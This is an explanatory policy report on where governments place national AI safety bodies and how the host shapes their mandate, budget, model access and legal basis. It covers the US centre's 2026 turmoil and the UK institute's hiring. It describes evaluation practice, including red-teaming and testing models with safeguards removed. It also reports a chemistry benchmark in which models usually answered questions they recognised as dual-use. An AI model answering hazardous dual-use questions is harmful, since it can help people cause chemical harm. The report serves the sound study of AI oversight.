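# Where governments house their AI safety bodies, and how the host affects mandate and capacity

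## What national AI safety bodies are and what placement means

A national AI safety body is a state-backed organisation that tests advanced AI models and studies the risks they pose. The United Kingdom launched the first in November 2023, the United States announced its own in the same week, and governments in Europe, Asia, North America and Australia have since followed. These bodies focus mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most cannot order a company to do anything. Most also sit inside an older organisation set up for other purposes, such as a standards agency in the United States, the Cabinet Office in the United Kingdom and the European Commission in the European Union. Placement means the host organisation and the terms on which the body operates within it.

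### From one taskforce to many institutes

The British body began as a taskforce for which safety was one aim among several. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Michelle Donelan, his technology secretary, announced the Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. Foundation models are AI systems trained on very large data sets that can be used for many different tasks. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* (2023) promised "sovereign" national capabilities, wide adoption of the technology across the economy and pilots in public services within six months. Ministers modelled the taskforce on the pandemic's Vaccines Taskforce and had it report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. In September they renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce.

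Sunak then hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Donelan (2023) told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that Sunak had already announced a permanent institute on 26 October. The government launched it on the summit's second day. The governments at the summit, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that frontier AI poses particular risks and named misuse, loss of control, cybersecurity and biotechnology as concerns. The institute's remit covered broadly the same risks. It took over the taskforce's research and testing, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Policy officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the taskforce's other work, which was finding uses for AI in the public sector and building up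 national capability. This split gave the institute the narrow technical brief that other countries later copied.

In the same week, the US Department of Commerce announced plans in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) to build an institute through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute would help the department carry out duties that Biden's executive order on AI had given it days earlier.

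Japan set up its own institute in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) grouped the British, American and Japanese bodies as the "first wave" because the process that led to the Bletchley summit shaped all three. The European Union instead gave the role to its AI Office, which it was setting up to enforce the AI Act, and Singapore gave it to a Digital Trust Centre that dated from 2022. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form the international network that now links these bodies. *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024), a comparison by the think tank CFG, left out five of the signatories (Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy and South Korea) because they had announced no substantial detail. Some of those gaps have since closed. In May 2026, for instance, the UK's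 AI Security Institute announced a closer partnership with an Australian AI Safety Institute.

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Here, "the UK institute" refers to the body under either name. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, when NIST (2025) confirmed that it would stay within the agency. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "The US centre" refers to it under all three names.

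### The definition of 2024 and the bodies that have outgrown it

Araujo and colleagues define the first-wave institutes as technical government institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They add that such an institute is not in charge of all of a government's work on AI and stays small enough to avoid the procedures of a large bureaucracy.

They give a reason for each trait. An institute that is part of the state has a claim on sensitive information from other agencies, and companies have a motive to cooperate with it because they may face tougher rules if they refuse. Technical focus helps with hiring; the American and British institutes had recruited well-known researchers such as Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving. Staying out of regulation spares staff the paperwork and political fights that come with power over an industry. These reasons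 are plausible, but in October 2024 they rested on three organisations, each about a year old or younger, and the only regulator available for comparison had just begun operating.

The same study identifies three functions: research, standards and cooperation. Research is mainly empirical work on finding and reducing risks. One British example is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Standards work turns research findings into guidelines for industry, such as the US centre's 2024 draft on managing the misuse of powerful models. Cooperation covers agreements with companies and foreign counterparts, the sharing of results, and efforts to build scientific consensus. Testing models is part of all three, so Araujo and colleagues treat it as the core activity rather than a fourth function.

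*AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024) instead lists evaluation, foundational research and information exchange, the same three functions as in the British founding paper. It does not list standards separately. The difference probably stems partly from where each body sits. The American institute belongs to a standards agency, whereas in Britain standard-setting was the job of a separate AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads, so an observer's list will depend on which country they start from.

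The EU AI Office has never fit the definition. Araujo and colleagues set it apart because it enforces a law, can demand information from companies and can penalise them. CFG went further and argued that it is not an AI safety institute at all, because its founders designed it around the AI Act and added the institute's duties afterwards.

The US centre has since moved away from this definition. It is still a technical government body without regulatory powers. But according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate now includes assessing foreign adversaries' systems and the state of international competition, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and helping to secure American dominance of international standards. Those are aims of trade and industrial policy. Its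 testing still concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, much as it did in 2024.

The UK institute's remit has narrowed. In 2023 its priorities included bias, effects on democracy and other harms to society. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, report that when the institute was renamed in 2025, its remit dropped bias and freedom of speech and focused on serious risks with security implications. It still meets the main terms of the definition. The Japanese institute fitted poorly into the first wave from the start, because it had said it would draw on the work of others and do no research and development of its own.

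A definition that excludes regulators, or requires the word "safety" in a body's name, would therefore leave out bodies that do much the same testing. The broader term "AI safety body" covers them all, whatever their official names and whether or not they hold legal powers.

### What an evaluation involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Evaluators start with a specific danger, for example that a person without training could use a model to make a chemical weapon. They design tasks that test for this danger and decide how to score the answers. Then they get access to the model, run it on the tasks and compare its scores with an expert's judgement, an older model's results or the results of people working without AI. Finally, they write down which conclusions the results support and what remains unknown.

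One example of this work is a 2026 chemistry test, described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models, built it in partnership with the US centre. Experts put together 600 questions on matters such as molecular design and synthesis, all of them "dual-use", meaning that the same answer could serve a good purpose or a bad one. Reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. The team did not publish the questions, because models learn from widely available tests, which inflates their scores. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the set. By its own figures, the models were right about half the time and the best of them about 67% of the time. The finding on safeguards was more telling, because models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dual-use.

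A test like this measures the quality of a model's answers, but evaluators need human participants to learn whether those answers would help a novice get further in a laboratory. Kore and Dhawan distinguish four kinds of evaluation: automated capability tests, such as the chemistry set; red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to make it produce harmful output; human uplift studies, which examine how much a model adds to what people can do unaided; and tests of agents, which are systems that carry out sequences of actions with some autonomy.

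The British founding paper said that an evaluation is not a pass-or-fail test, and that the institute would not declare a system "safe" or be responsible for a decision to release it. It also said that evaluations may miss the upper limits of what a model can do. This problem is basic, because a model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to draw it out.

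A pre-deployment test is an evaluation that takes place before the developer releases the model. It can use the same tasks as a test after release, but the developer gives evaluators access to a version that the public cannot yet use and can still act on what they report. The UK's AI Safety Institute stated in its third progress report, in February 2024, that it had begun such tests. Later that year Anthropic gave it access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the American institute received the results. Small changes to a system can alter its behaviour unpredictably, as researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute have warned, so a finding about the tested version may not hold for the released one. Testing after release does not have this weakness to the same degree.

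Evaluators' level of access to a model also varies. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access lets them examine the model's inner workings. They may see the model before or after the developer has tuned its behaviour, which matters because tuning can hide an ability that a determined user might recover. Variengien and Martinet argue that the access offered voluntarily in 2024, which was only through a programming interface, might not be enough for a thorough evaluation.

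### Why most bodies need the companies' consent

The models belong to private companies, and in most countries the AI safety body has no legal right to see them before release. The British founding paper acknowledged that the institute's research and evaluations would depend on access, and it relied on leading companies' pledge to give the taskforce priority access. The US centre works through voluntary agreements with developers. Among the bodies that Variengien and Martinet discuss, only the EU AI Office can use legal powers if a developer refuses access.

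Government bodies need consent to test models, just as independent researchers do. The founding paper argues for government testing because tests bearing on national security require very sensitive knowledge, which only a government can hold. A private tester cannot easily check a model's advice on a pathogen if the correct answer is secret. This argument is strong for biological, chemical and some cyber risks and much weaker for the rest. It also does not apply equally to every AI safety body, since the US centre's mandate to lead evaluations covers only unclassified ones.

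When access depends on consent, a company can delay, narrow the access it offers or decline. Press reports in April 2024 claimed that developers were holding back models from the UK institute, which the institute denied. Araujo and colleagues argue in favour of voluntary access because it keeps relations with industry productive while the prospect of regulation still puts pressure on companies. CFG reports, with the caveat that the evidence is anecdotal, that some developers said they chose to work with the UK institute because it did the best work. If that is right, skilled staff can secure some of the access that a statute would otherwise have to compel, but only while companies find the relationship worthwhile.

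### The four parts of placement

People usually describe placement by naming a parent organisation: the American body is "in NIST", the Japanese one is "in the Information-technology Promotion Agency". That leaves out a good deal. Placement has four parts:

- The host is the organisation that employs the body's staff, holds its budget or supplies its legal personality.
- The legal basis is the act that brought the body into being and on which it continues to rest, such as a statute, an executive order or a ministerial decision.
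- The reporting line runs from the head of the body to the official or minister to whom that person answers.
- The division of labour settles which tasks belong to the body and which belong to other parts of the state.

These can vary independently. Suppose a country's AI safety body has 30 staff on the payroll of the national measurement laboratory. A cabinet decision created the body, and the cabinet must renew it every three years. Its director reports to the prime minister's security adviser, not to the head of the laboratory, and the intelligence service keeps all tests that involve secret material. A new government then has the director report to the minister for industry instead. The staff keep their desks, contracts and budget, so a table of hosts would show no change. But the minister, whose concerns differ from the adviser's, is now the first to hear about a dangerous model and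 can ask for the next test.

Real cases come close to this. Staff of the US centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office while remaining in the Department of Commerce, according to two unnamed former officials cited in the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Written descriptions can also blur the parts. Araujo and colleagues place Japan's institute under the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation in one passage and in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry, in another. Both descriptions may be accurate if one concerns political direction and the other the host.

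The division of labour within a host department or agency is easy to overlook, but it can change what a comparison between safety bodies means. The UK institute shares a department with officials who promote AI adoption in the public sector, as it did before the government moved both to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. The founding paper assigned that promotion to the officials, not the institute. In the United States, NIST staff outside the centre ran a separate programme with its own plans to evaluate models, so treating all of NIST's AI work as the centre's would overstate what the centre does.

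### Mandate, capacity and authority

Placement matters if it changes what a body can achieve. Mandate, capacity and authority need to be considered separately. A body's mandate is what it has been instructed or permitted to do, by law or by decision. Its capacity is the money, staff, expertise, computing power and model access it has for the job. Its authority is its power to make companies or other parts of government act.

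A body can have a mandate, legal authority or capacity without having the others. In autumn 2024 the American institute had the most detailed evaluation plans of the first wave, but only the British one had published significant results. The American institute's mandate exceeded its capacity, or at least the capacity outsiders could see. The EU AI Office had authority that no first-wave institute had, yet CFG noted that more than 104 days after its launch it still lacked a head for its AI safety unit and a chief scientist. Those early vacancies are little guide to the office today, but they show that a legal power to demand a model is of limited use without people who can test it. The UK institute, by contrast, had money and researchers but no powers of compulsion.

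The distinction also guards against assuming that a body's host explains its results. The UK institute grew fast inside a ministry, but CFG credits the pace to Sunak's strong personal support. A prime minister who cares about the subject may give the new body both a prominent home and a large budget, in which case neither caused the other.

The table below lists the host and founding year of six bodies. Official pages from 2026 confirm the first two rows. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* lists the institute as part of the Cabinet Office, where the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved it in July, and the US centre still appears on NIST's site. The other four rows show the hosts as of 2024, based on that year's comparisons by Araujo and colleagues and by CFG. The French entry is the AI Evaluation Centre as it existed in 2024.

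| Country or region | Host | Year founded |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Cabinet Office | 2023 |
| United States | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Department of Commerce | 2023 |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | 2024 |
| European Union | European Commission, in its directorate-general for digital policy (DG Connect) | 2024 |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, with the Infocomm Media Development Authority as parent agency | 2022; AI safety institute since 2024 |
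| France | Inria, the national computer science institute, and the Laboratory for Metrology and Testing, jointly | 2024 |

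## Inside a standards agency: the United States

NIST, the federal measurement agency that hosts the US centre, distributes the official time, calibrates instruments, sells reference materials that laboratories use to check their results, and keeps a public database of known software flaws. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 2,729 positions, including 1,188 in core metrology, the science of measurement, and 93 in AI. The agency's director, Arvind Raman, is also an under secretary in the Department of Commerce, whose mission is economic growth.

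NIST's influence comes from technical documents that companies choose to follow, or that other agencies and customers write into their own rules and contracts. It is not a regulator and cannot order a company to withdraw a product, hand over data or pay a fine. *Super intelligence* (2017), a NIST web page last revised in September 2026, describes the agency's AI work as research, testing, guidelines, standards and help with applying best practices, with no mention of licensing or enforcement.

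### What the centre took from its host

Measurement scientists treat a test result as a figure with an error attached. Before they trust the figure, they ask whether another laboratory would get the same one and which details of the procedure it depends on. AI evaluation needs this habit, because a model's score can change with the wording of a question, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts it gets. Some of the centre's work in 2026 dealt with such problems of method. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, mentions draft guidance on automated benchmark tests and a project with the non-profit OpenMined on evaluating systems while keeping data confidential. (CAISI was the centre's abbreviation after the renaming of June 2025.)

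The centre also issues guidance the way NIST does. Staff publish a draft, anyone may comment, and companies don't have to follow the final text. In November, the centre opened a 90-day comment period on a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is short for "super intelligence", which NIST now uses where one would expect "AI". The procedure is slow for a field in which new models appear every few weeks, but it gives outside experts a chance to find mistakes before a method spreads.

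The centre also inherited working relations with industry from NIST. In February 2026 it launched a programme on AI agents with NIST's much older Information Technology Laboratory. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* leaves the leading role in writing standards to companies. NIST's role is to convene the companies, collect written evidence, research agent security and hold listening sessions on what keeps businesses from adopting agents. A small office could hardly have run all this alone. The programme also has a commercial purpose, since NIST wants it to spread the use of agents and secure American dominance of the technology.

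NIST could not give the centre much money. The centre is a small part of NIST's AI budget, which is itself a small part of the agency's laboratory budget. For fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), Congress directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement. In the wording that Federal Budget IQ quotes, "up to" $10 million of this was for the centre, which therefore had no guaranteed minimum. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal* reported that the same agreement gave NIST the additional task of evaluating American and Chinese AI capabilities.

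The table compares 2026 with the president's request for 2027. The figures come from NIST's submission and from *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by two of its officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The last row leaves out one-off projects that Congress added in 2026.

| | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|
| US centre | $11.0 million | $28.0 million |
| All AI work at NIST | $56.0 million, 93 positions | $73.0 million, 127 positions |
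| NIST laboratory programmes | $843.9 million | $729.2 million |
| NIST as a whole | $1,183.9 million | $854.0 million |

In 2026 the centre received about 1.3% of the money for NIST's laboratories. The administration's request would raise its share to nearly 4% and cut the laboratories' total by about 14%. Fundamental metrology alone would lose $53 million. This is evidence that a science agency need not leave an AI safety body short of money, because the administration was willing to expand the centre while cutting other laboratory programmes. But the cuts are also a risk to the centre, which draws on the wider agency's expertise.

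The centre's staff numbers are harder to establish. The 93 positions cover everyone at NIST who works on AI, including people outside the centre, so they would overstate its size.

### A mandate that changed while the host stayed the same

In its first strategy, the strategic vision of May 2024, the institute set out to advance the science of AI safety, develop and spread safe practices, and support other institutions working on safety. That August it signed its first model-access agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI.

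In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Trump administration's commerce secretary, renamed the institute and gave it trade and industrial policy aims alongside its testing work. He also made it the government's main point of contact for companies that want their commercial AI systems tested.

In 2025 the body's mandate changed, but its host and most of its technical work did not. The mandate was easy to change because of its legal basis. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out that the executive branch created the body and Congress never formally authorised it. One secretary could therefore decide its aims and the next could replace them. The change is good evidence that a technical host does not by itself fix a body's purpose.

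The new brief also changed the centre's agreements with companies. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that these built on earlier partnerships, which the agency had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements cover evaluations before and after release as well as joint research. Their stated purposes include voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding within government of what AI can do and where international competition stands. A test may therefore serve both a developer who wants to fix a weakness before release and officials who want to know how far ahead American models are.

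### How the centre tests a model

Developers give the centre access to their models, often with safeguards reduced or removed so that refusals do not hide what the models can do. The centre's staff can score a model's attempt to break into a computer system, but specialists elsewhere in government know more about weapons and intelligence. The centre therefore convenes the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who regularly give feedback on evaluations and may take part in them.

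The partner agencies cannot use some of their knowledge on an open network because it is secret, so the 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments. The centre depends on its partners for this testing because its own mandate is unclassified. TRAINS is in effect a substitute for placing the centre inside a security agency, since the agencies keep their secret information and take part in the tests themselves.

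By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, a considerable number for an office of its size. Some were of leading models that remained unreleased. NIST's announcement does not name the models or distinguish tests done before release from those done after. A quick check and a month of expert work would each count as one evaluation. The total shows that developers were cooperating and that the centre was busy, but it gives little information about what the tests found or whether any company acted on the results.

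### The events of 2026

*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the centre's year from the AI policy news site Transformer, combines public record with reports from unnamed sources. The two should be treated separately. The article favours a stronger centre, and Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety research.

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, was in post when the centre announced the May agreements. Fall has since resigned, so the centre lost two directors in one year. These departures are on the public record, but the reason for Burns's removal is less certain. Transformer links it in part to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, without saying who made that connection. The explanation is plausible, since the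 administration and Anthropic were quarrelling at the time, but it is not documented.

Also in May, the Department of Commerce deleted, without explanation, the part of its website that described the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The terms are known from reprints of NIST's announcement. The deletion does not show that anyone cancelled the agreements.

In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer cites no order and names no official, so the halt's scope and the reason for it remain unclear. Two people familiar with the centre told the site that testing and research continued. The centre could also still publish guidance on method, such as the November draft on uplift.

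Even a halt limited to assessments removes much of what a standards agency offers. Measurement scientists publish so that others can repeat their work and find errors in it. When results stay inside government, outsiders cannot check them, and their effect depends on which officials read them and whether those officials care.

Transformer's account suggests that the centre had only a marginal part in two large decisions. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, and it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Department of Commerce, which houses the centre, formally made the decision on Anthropic's models. Yet Transformer describes the outcome as the product of a struggle among people close to the president, including Susie Wiles, his chief of staff, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and David Sacks, his former adviser on AI.

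Transformer repeats Politico's list of seven officials who discussed the response to Mythos. The list includes Lutnick and the under secretary responsible for export controls, but nobody from NIST. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities, and his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. He then held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, while Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access. If this account is right, others made the decision on other grounds, and the centre's tests had little influence on it. The account relies on people with an interest in how the story is told, and their competing claims about who had influence are hard to check.

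Developers publish model cards or system cards describing how they tested a model and what risks they found. Transformer notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute discovered and none from the US centre. This is better evidence of how visible the centre's work is than of how skilled its staff are, because American findings may be classified, the centre may have passed them on in confidence, and companies choose which outside testers to credit. Transformer counts the centre's staff among the strongest technical talent in Washington and names Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI.

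### The case for a standards agency

The strongest reason to keep the centre at NIST is that companies are willing to work with it. They give it unreleased models with the safeguards removed, which they might hesitate to give an agency that could fine them over the results. NIST sells no competing product and has long worked with industry on standards. Its scientific practices also give companies some assurance that a bad result reflects the model rather than the tester's politics.

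Being housed in a technical agency may also have helped the body survive. According to MeriTalk, it came through the change from Biden to Trump with a different name and mission statement. An office with "safety" in its name and the power to punish companies would have been an easier target for an administration opposed to regulation. In June 2026, members of both parties on the House Science Committee voted to establish the centre in law, which suggests that each side can accept a body of this kind.

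The events of the year support some of these arguments better than others. NIST could still offer sound methods, but it could not protect a director from the White House or keep the centre's findings public. NIST was also never fully neutral, because its parent department controls exports. A company that lets the centre test a model gives information to an office in the same department that can restrict the model's sale abroad. Transformer describes Anthropic's model going offline within days of being tested. That sequence could make other developers more cautious, even if the test did not cause the decision. No developer is known to have withdrawn for that reason.

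### The case against it

Critics point first to the centre's limited funding and authority. By Transformer's count, the centre has about $15 million this year, made up of its appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. The UK institute has almost six times as much. Neither developers nor other federal agencies are legally required to act on the centre's findings. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that the United States ought to be able to do what the UK institute does, given that the leading laboratories are American.

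Another objection is that the Commerce Department exists to create conditions for growth, while an AI safety body sometimes has to report that a profitable product is dangerous. Some lawmakers have therefore considered housing the body in another department, according to two people familiar with talks in the House Science Committee. The Department of Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The Department of War knows about military uses, and the State Department knows about diplomacy. The tension also exists within NIST. For example, one project in its partnership with the Department of Energy uses AI agents to raise the production of civilian and military drones tenfold in two years.

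A new host would solve only part of the problem. Moving the centre to the Department of Energy would bring it closer to nuclear weapons experts and large computers, but only a statute can oblige a developer to cooperate. The centre was already part of the Commerce Department, which formally made the decisions on Mythos and Fable, so the evidence does not suggest that distance from the department kept it out of those decisions. The commerce secretary himself seems to have had less influence than several others. Money is an even weaker reason to move the centre, because Congress sets its budget and could raise it while the centre stays at NIST.

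### Bills to give the centre a legal basis

The centre has had appropriations but no authorisation. An authorisation is a law that establishes a body or programme, sets out what it may do and usually specifies how much Congress may spend on it. An appropriation is a law that provides the money, normally for one year.

The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would amend a 2020 law on national AI research to write the centre's present work into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill also calls for a study of whether to give the centre more powers and funding, and whether to move it out of NIST, either to another Commerce office or to a standalone agency within the department. It would thus settle the centre's right to exist but postpone the dispute over where to house it. A statute would make it harder for a later administration to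 abolish the centre by decree, and might help it attract staff who want a secure job. It would do less to prevent interference of the kind seen in 2026, since the centre could still lose its director if the White House objected.

The committee approved the bill on 25 June 2026 by 29 votes to 0. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, double the 2026 appropriation but $8 million below what the administration requested for 2027. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsors the bill, called the sum insufficient. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to lift a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, then withdrew both. He conceded that nobody yet knew how much money the centre needed. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman,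 supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill.

Unnamed sources gave Transformer a more procedural explanation, that a House rule kept the bill from exceeding the $20 million ceiling the Appropriations Committee had set. They also said the rule stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them, whereas Roll Call describes Obernolte offering and withdrawing them in the meeting. In both accounts, the sum stayed at $20 million for reasons that had little to do with the centre's workload.

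The figure of $100 million comes from a broader proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released the nearly 270-page draft on 4 June. It would authorise that amount for each year from 2027 to 2029. By Transformer's reading, it would take the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The centre would also license and oversee private auditors of AI models. A large developer would have to engage a licensed auditor, though it would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

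That job would bring the centre close to regulation, because the centre would decide who may audit, and companies could no longer treat all contact with it as voluntary. This is why the move out of NIST makes more sense. A measurement agency that starts licensing firms risks its reputation for neutrality, which persuades companies to share their models. Under the draft, the centre would lose some of the benefits of being in a standards agency but gain a modest amount of authority and several times the funding.

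Other members of Congress have introduced bills that differ on the host. In February 2026 four senators from both parties introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would establish the centre in law as part of NIST and widen the government's authority to hire AI experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Under a House bill of November, the American AI Security Act, the Commerce Department would write the rules, but developers would have to submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency, the government's signals intelligence service, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. They could generally deploy those models only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. The centre itself cannot require such a review.

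### Where the bills and the budget stand

At the start of December 2026, neither the AI Security and Innovation Act nor the Obernolte-Trahan draft had become law. The draft had met opposition over a clause that would bar states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models. Its sponsors divided most of it into 11 bills. The auditing provisions went into a separate measure, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September, when Obernolte told an industry conference that Congress could recombine them for a vote in December.

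Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January. House Republicans hoped to pass the summer's legislation, including $100 million a year for the centre, before the new Congress opens on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, a Russian newspaper report of 24 November. Trahan has less reason to hurry. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. On 19 November she published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws, but a week later Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that no new bill text had followed. Any bill that has not passed when the old Congress ends will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

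Without a statute, it is also difficult to move the centre officially. The 2026 spending package bars agencies from shifting funds to relocate offices or employees unless Congress approves. Changing whom staff report to is easier. Some senior staff, for example, began reporting to the White House.

The appropriation for 2027 is unfinished too. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on 13 May. *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026), by COSSA, an association of social science organisations, found that the bill would cut federal science agencies by less than the president requested. But it would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than he requested. An increase for the centre on the scale of the request would therefore have to come largely from funding for other laboratory work.

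The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year and before its members had voted on it. The *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the fields in which the committee wants NIST to strengthen American competitiveness. Until the two chambers agree on a single text, the government depends on stopgap laws, which usually hold agencies to the previous year's rate of spending. For the centre, that would mean about $10 million a year instead of the $28 million requested.

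## Inside a ministry: the United Kingdom and Australia

Congress is debating a legal basis for the US centre, but the British and Australian institutes operate without one. Ministers created the UK institute by executive decision and have since changed its name, remit and host department the same way. From November 2023 until its move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, it was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry for research funding, digital government and the technology industry. In November 2025, Australia announced an institute inside a similar ministry, its Department of Industry, Science and Resources. By 2026 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff, while the Australian one was still recruiting.

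### How a ministry unit works

A directorate is a section of a ministry led by a senior official. It has no legal personality, so the ministry employs its researchers, owns its computers and signs its contracts. Its staff are civil servants, who must serve whichever government is in office impartially. The director answers to more senior officials and, through them, to the permanent secretary, the ministry's top civil servant. The permanent secretary is also the accounting officer, who must ensure that spending is proper, feasible and good value. A minister who wants to proceed with spending that fails these tests must give a formal written direction. The minister answers to Parliament for what the directorate does.

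An arm's-length body has more separation from ministers. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) lists 14 public bodies, including the Met Office, the communications regulator Ofcom, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. Each has its own governance structure, and most have a chief executive. Ministers usually appoint the non-executive directors, and a senior official at the ministry oversees the relationship. The list includes the National Physical Laboratory, the British counterpart of NIST, but not the UK institute, so ministers had a measurement agency available and put the institute in the ministry instead.

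The head of an arm's-length body can point to a board or a statute when a minister dislikes its work. The head of a directorate has no such protection but works alongside the minister's policy officials and can warn the minister without going through another organisation. DSIT has recently favoured the closer arrangement for other work too, absorbing the broadband agency Building Digital UK in November 2025 and the UK Space Agency in April 2026. These changes required DSIT (2026) to redraw the lines of accountability in its accounting officer system statement.

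### Hiring in competition with AI companies

Being inside a ministry put the UK institute at a disadvantage in hiring, because civil servants must be chosen on merit through fair and open competition. In *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*, Kate Owen, head of the Civil Service Commission, which regulates these appointments, traces the rule to the nineteenth-century Northcote-Trevelyan report. Parliament put it into law in 2010. The rule keeps ministers from giving jobs to their friends, but open competitions take time, and the people the institute wanted had other offers. These candidates normally expect to start within about a week of applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

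The 2010 law lets the commission exempt appointments when the needs of the civil service justify it. The institute approached the commission in 2024. DSIT argued for exemption on the grounds that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal and that the rest of government lacked the specialised AI skills the team needed.

The commission responded by piloting "class approvals". It set conditions for a type of role and for how the institute filled it, including several technical and behavioural interviews. Under these conditions, the institute could appoint a small number of people without a full open competition. The institute then reported on the appointments, and the commission checked that it had met the conditions. As its confidence grew, the commission expanded the pilot and raised the number of exceptions DSIT could make. It has since extended the approach to other organisations.

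The institute filled senior scientific posts in this way. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists its Head of Testing and its Head of Alignment, who leads research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The Head of Testing's appointment is temporary and lasts 24 months, which suggests a weakness of the method. Some specialists hired for a fixed period will have to compete for a permanent post or leave soon after they have learned how government works.

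The commission's account of the pilot is favourable to both parties and omits how many people were hired and how long it took. It is still good evidence that the institute needed special permission. Staff of bodies such as UKRI are generally not civil servants, so an institute at arm's length could have avoided much of this procedure. Being inside a ministry therefore does not explain the institute's success in hiring, and if anything the institute succeeded by getting round a rule that came with its host.

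Some recruits had worked for the companies whose models the institute tests. Geoffrey Irving, for example, had been at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Adam Beaumont, who joined as director in 2025, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute had gathered experts from around the world with direct experience of frontier AI. Such people know how developers build and test their models, but they may also have friends at those companies, own shares in them or later take jobs there.

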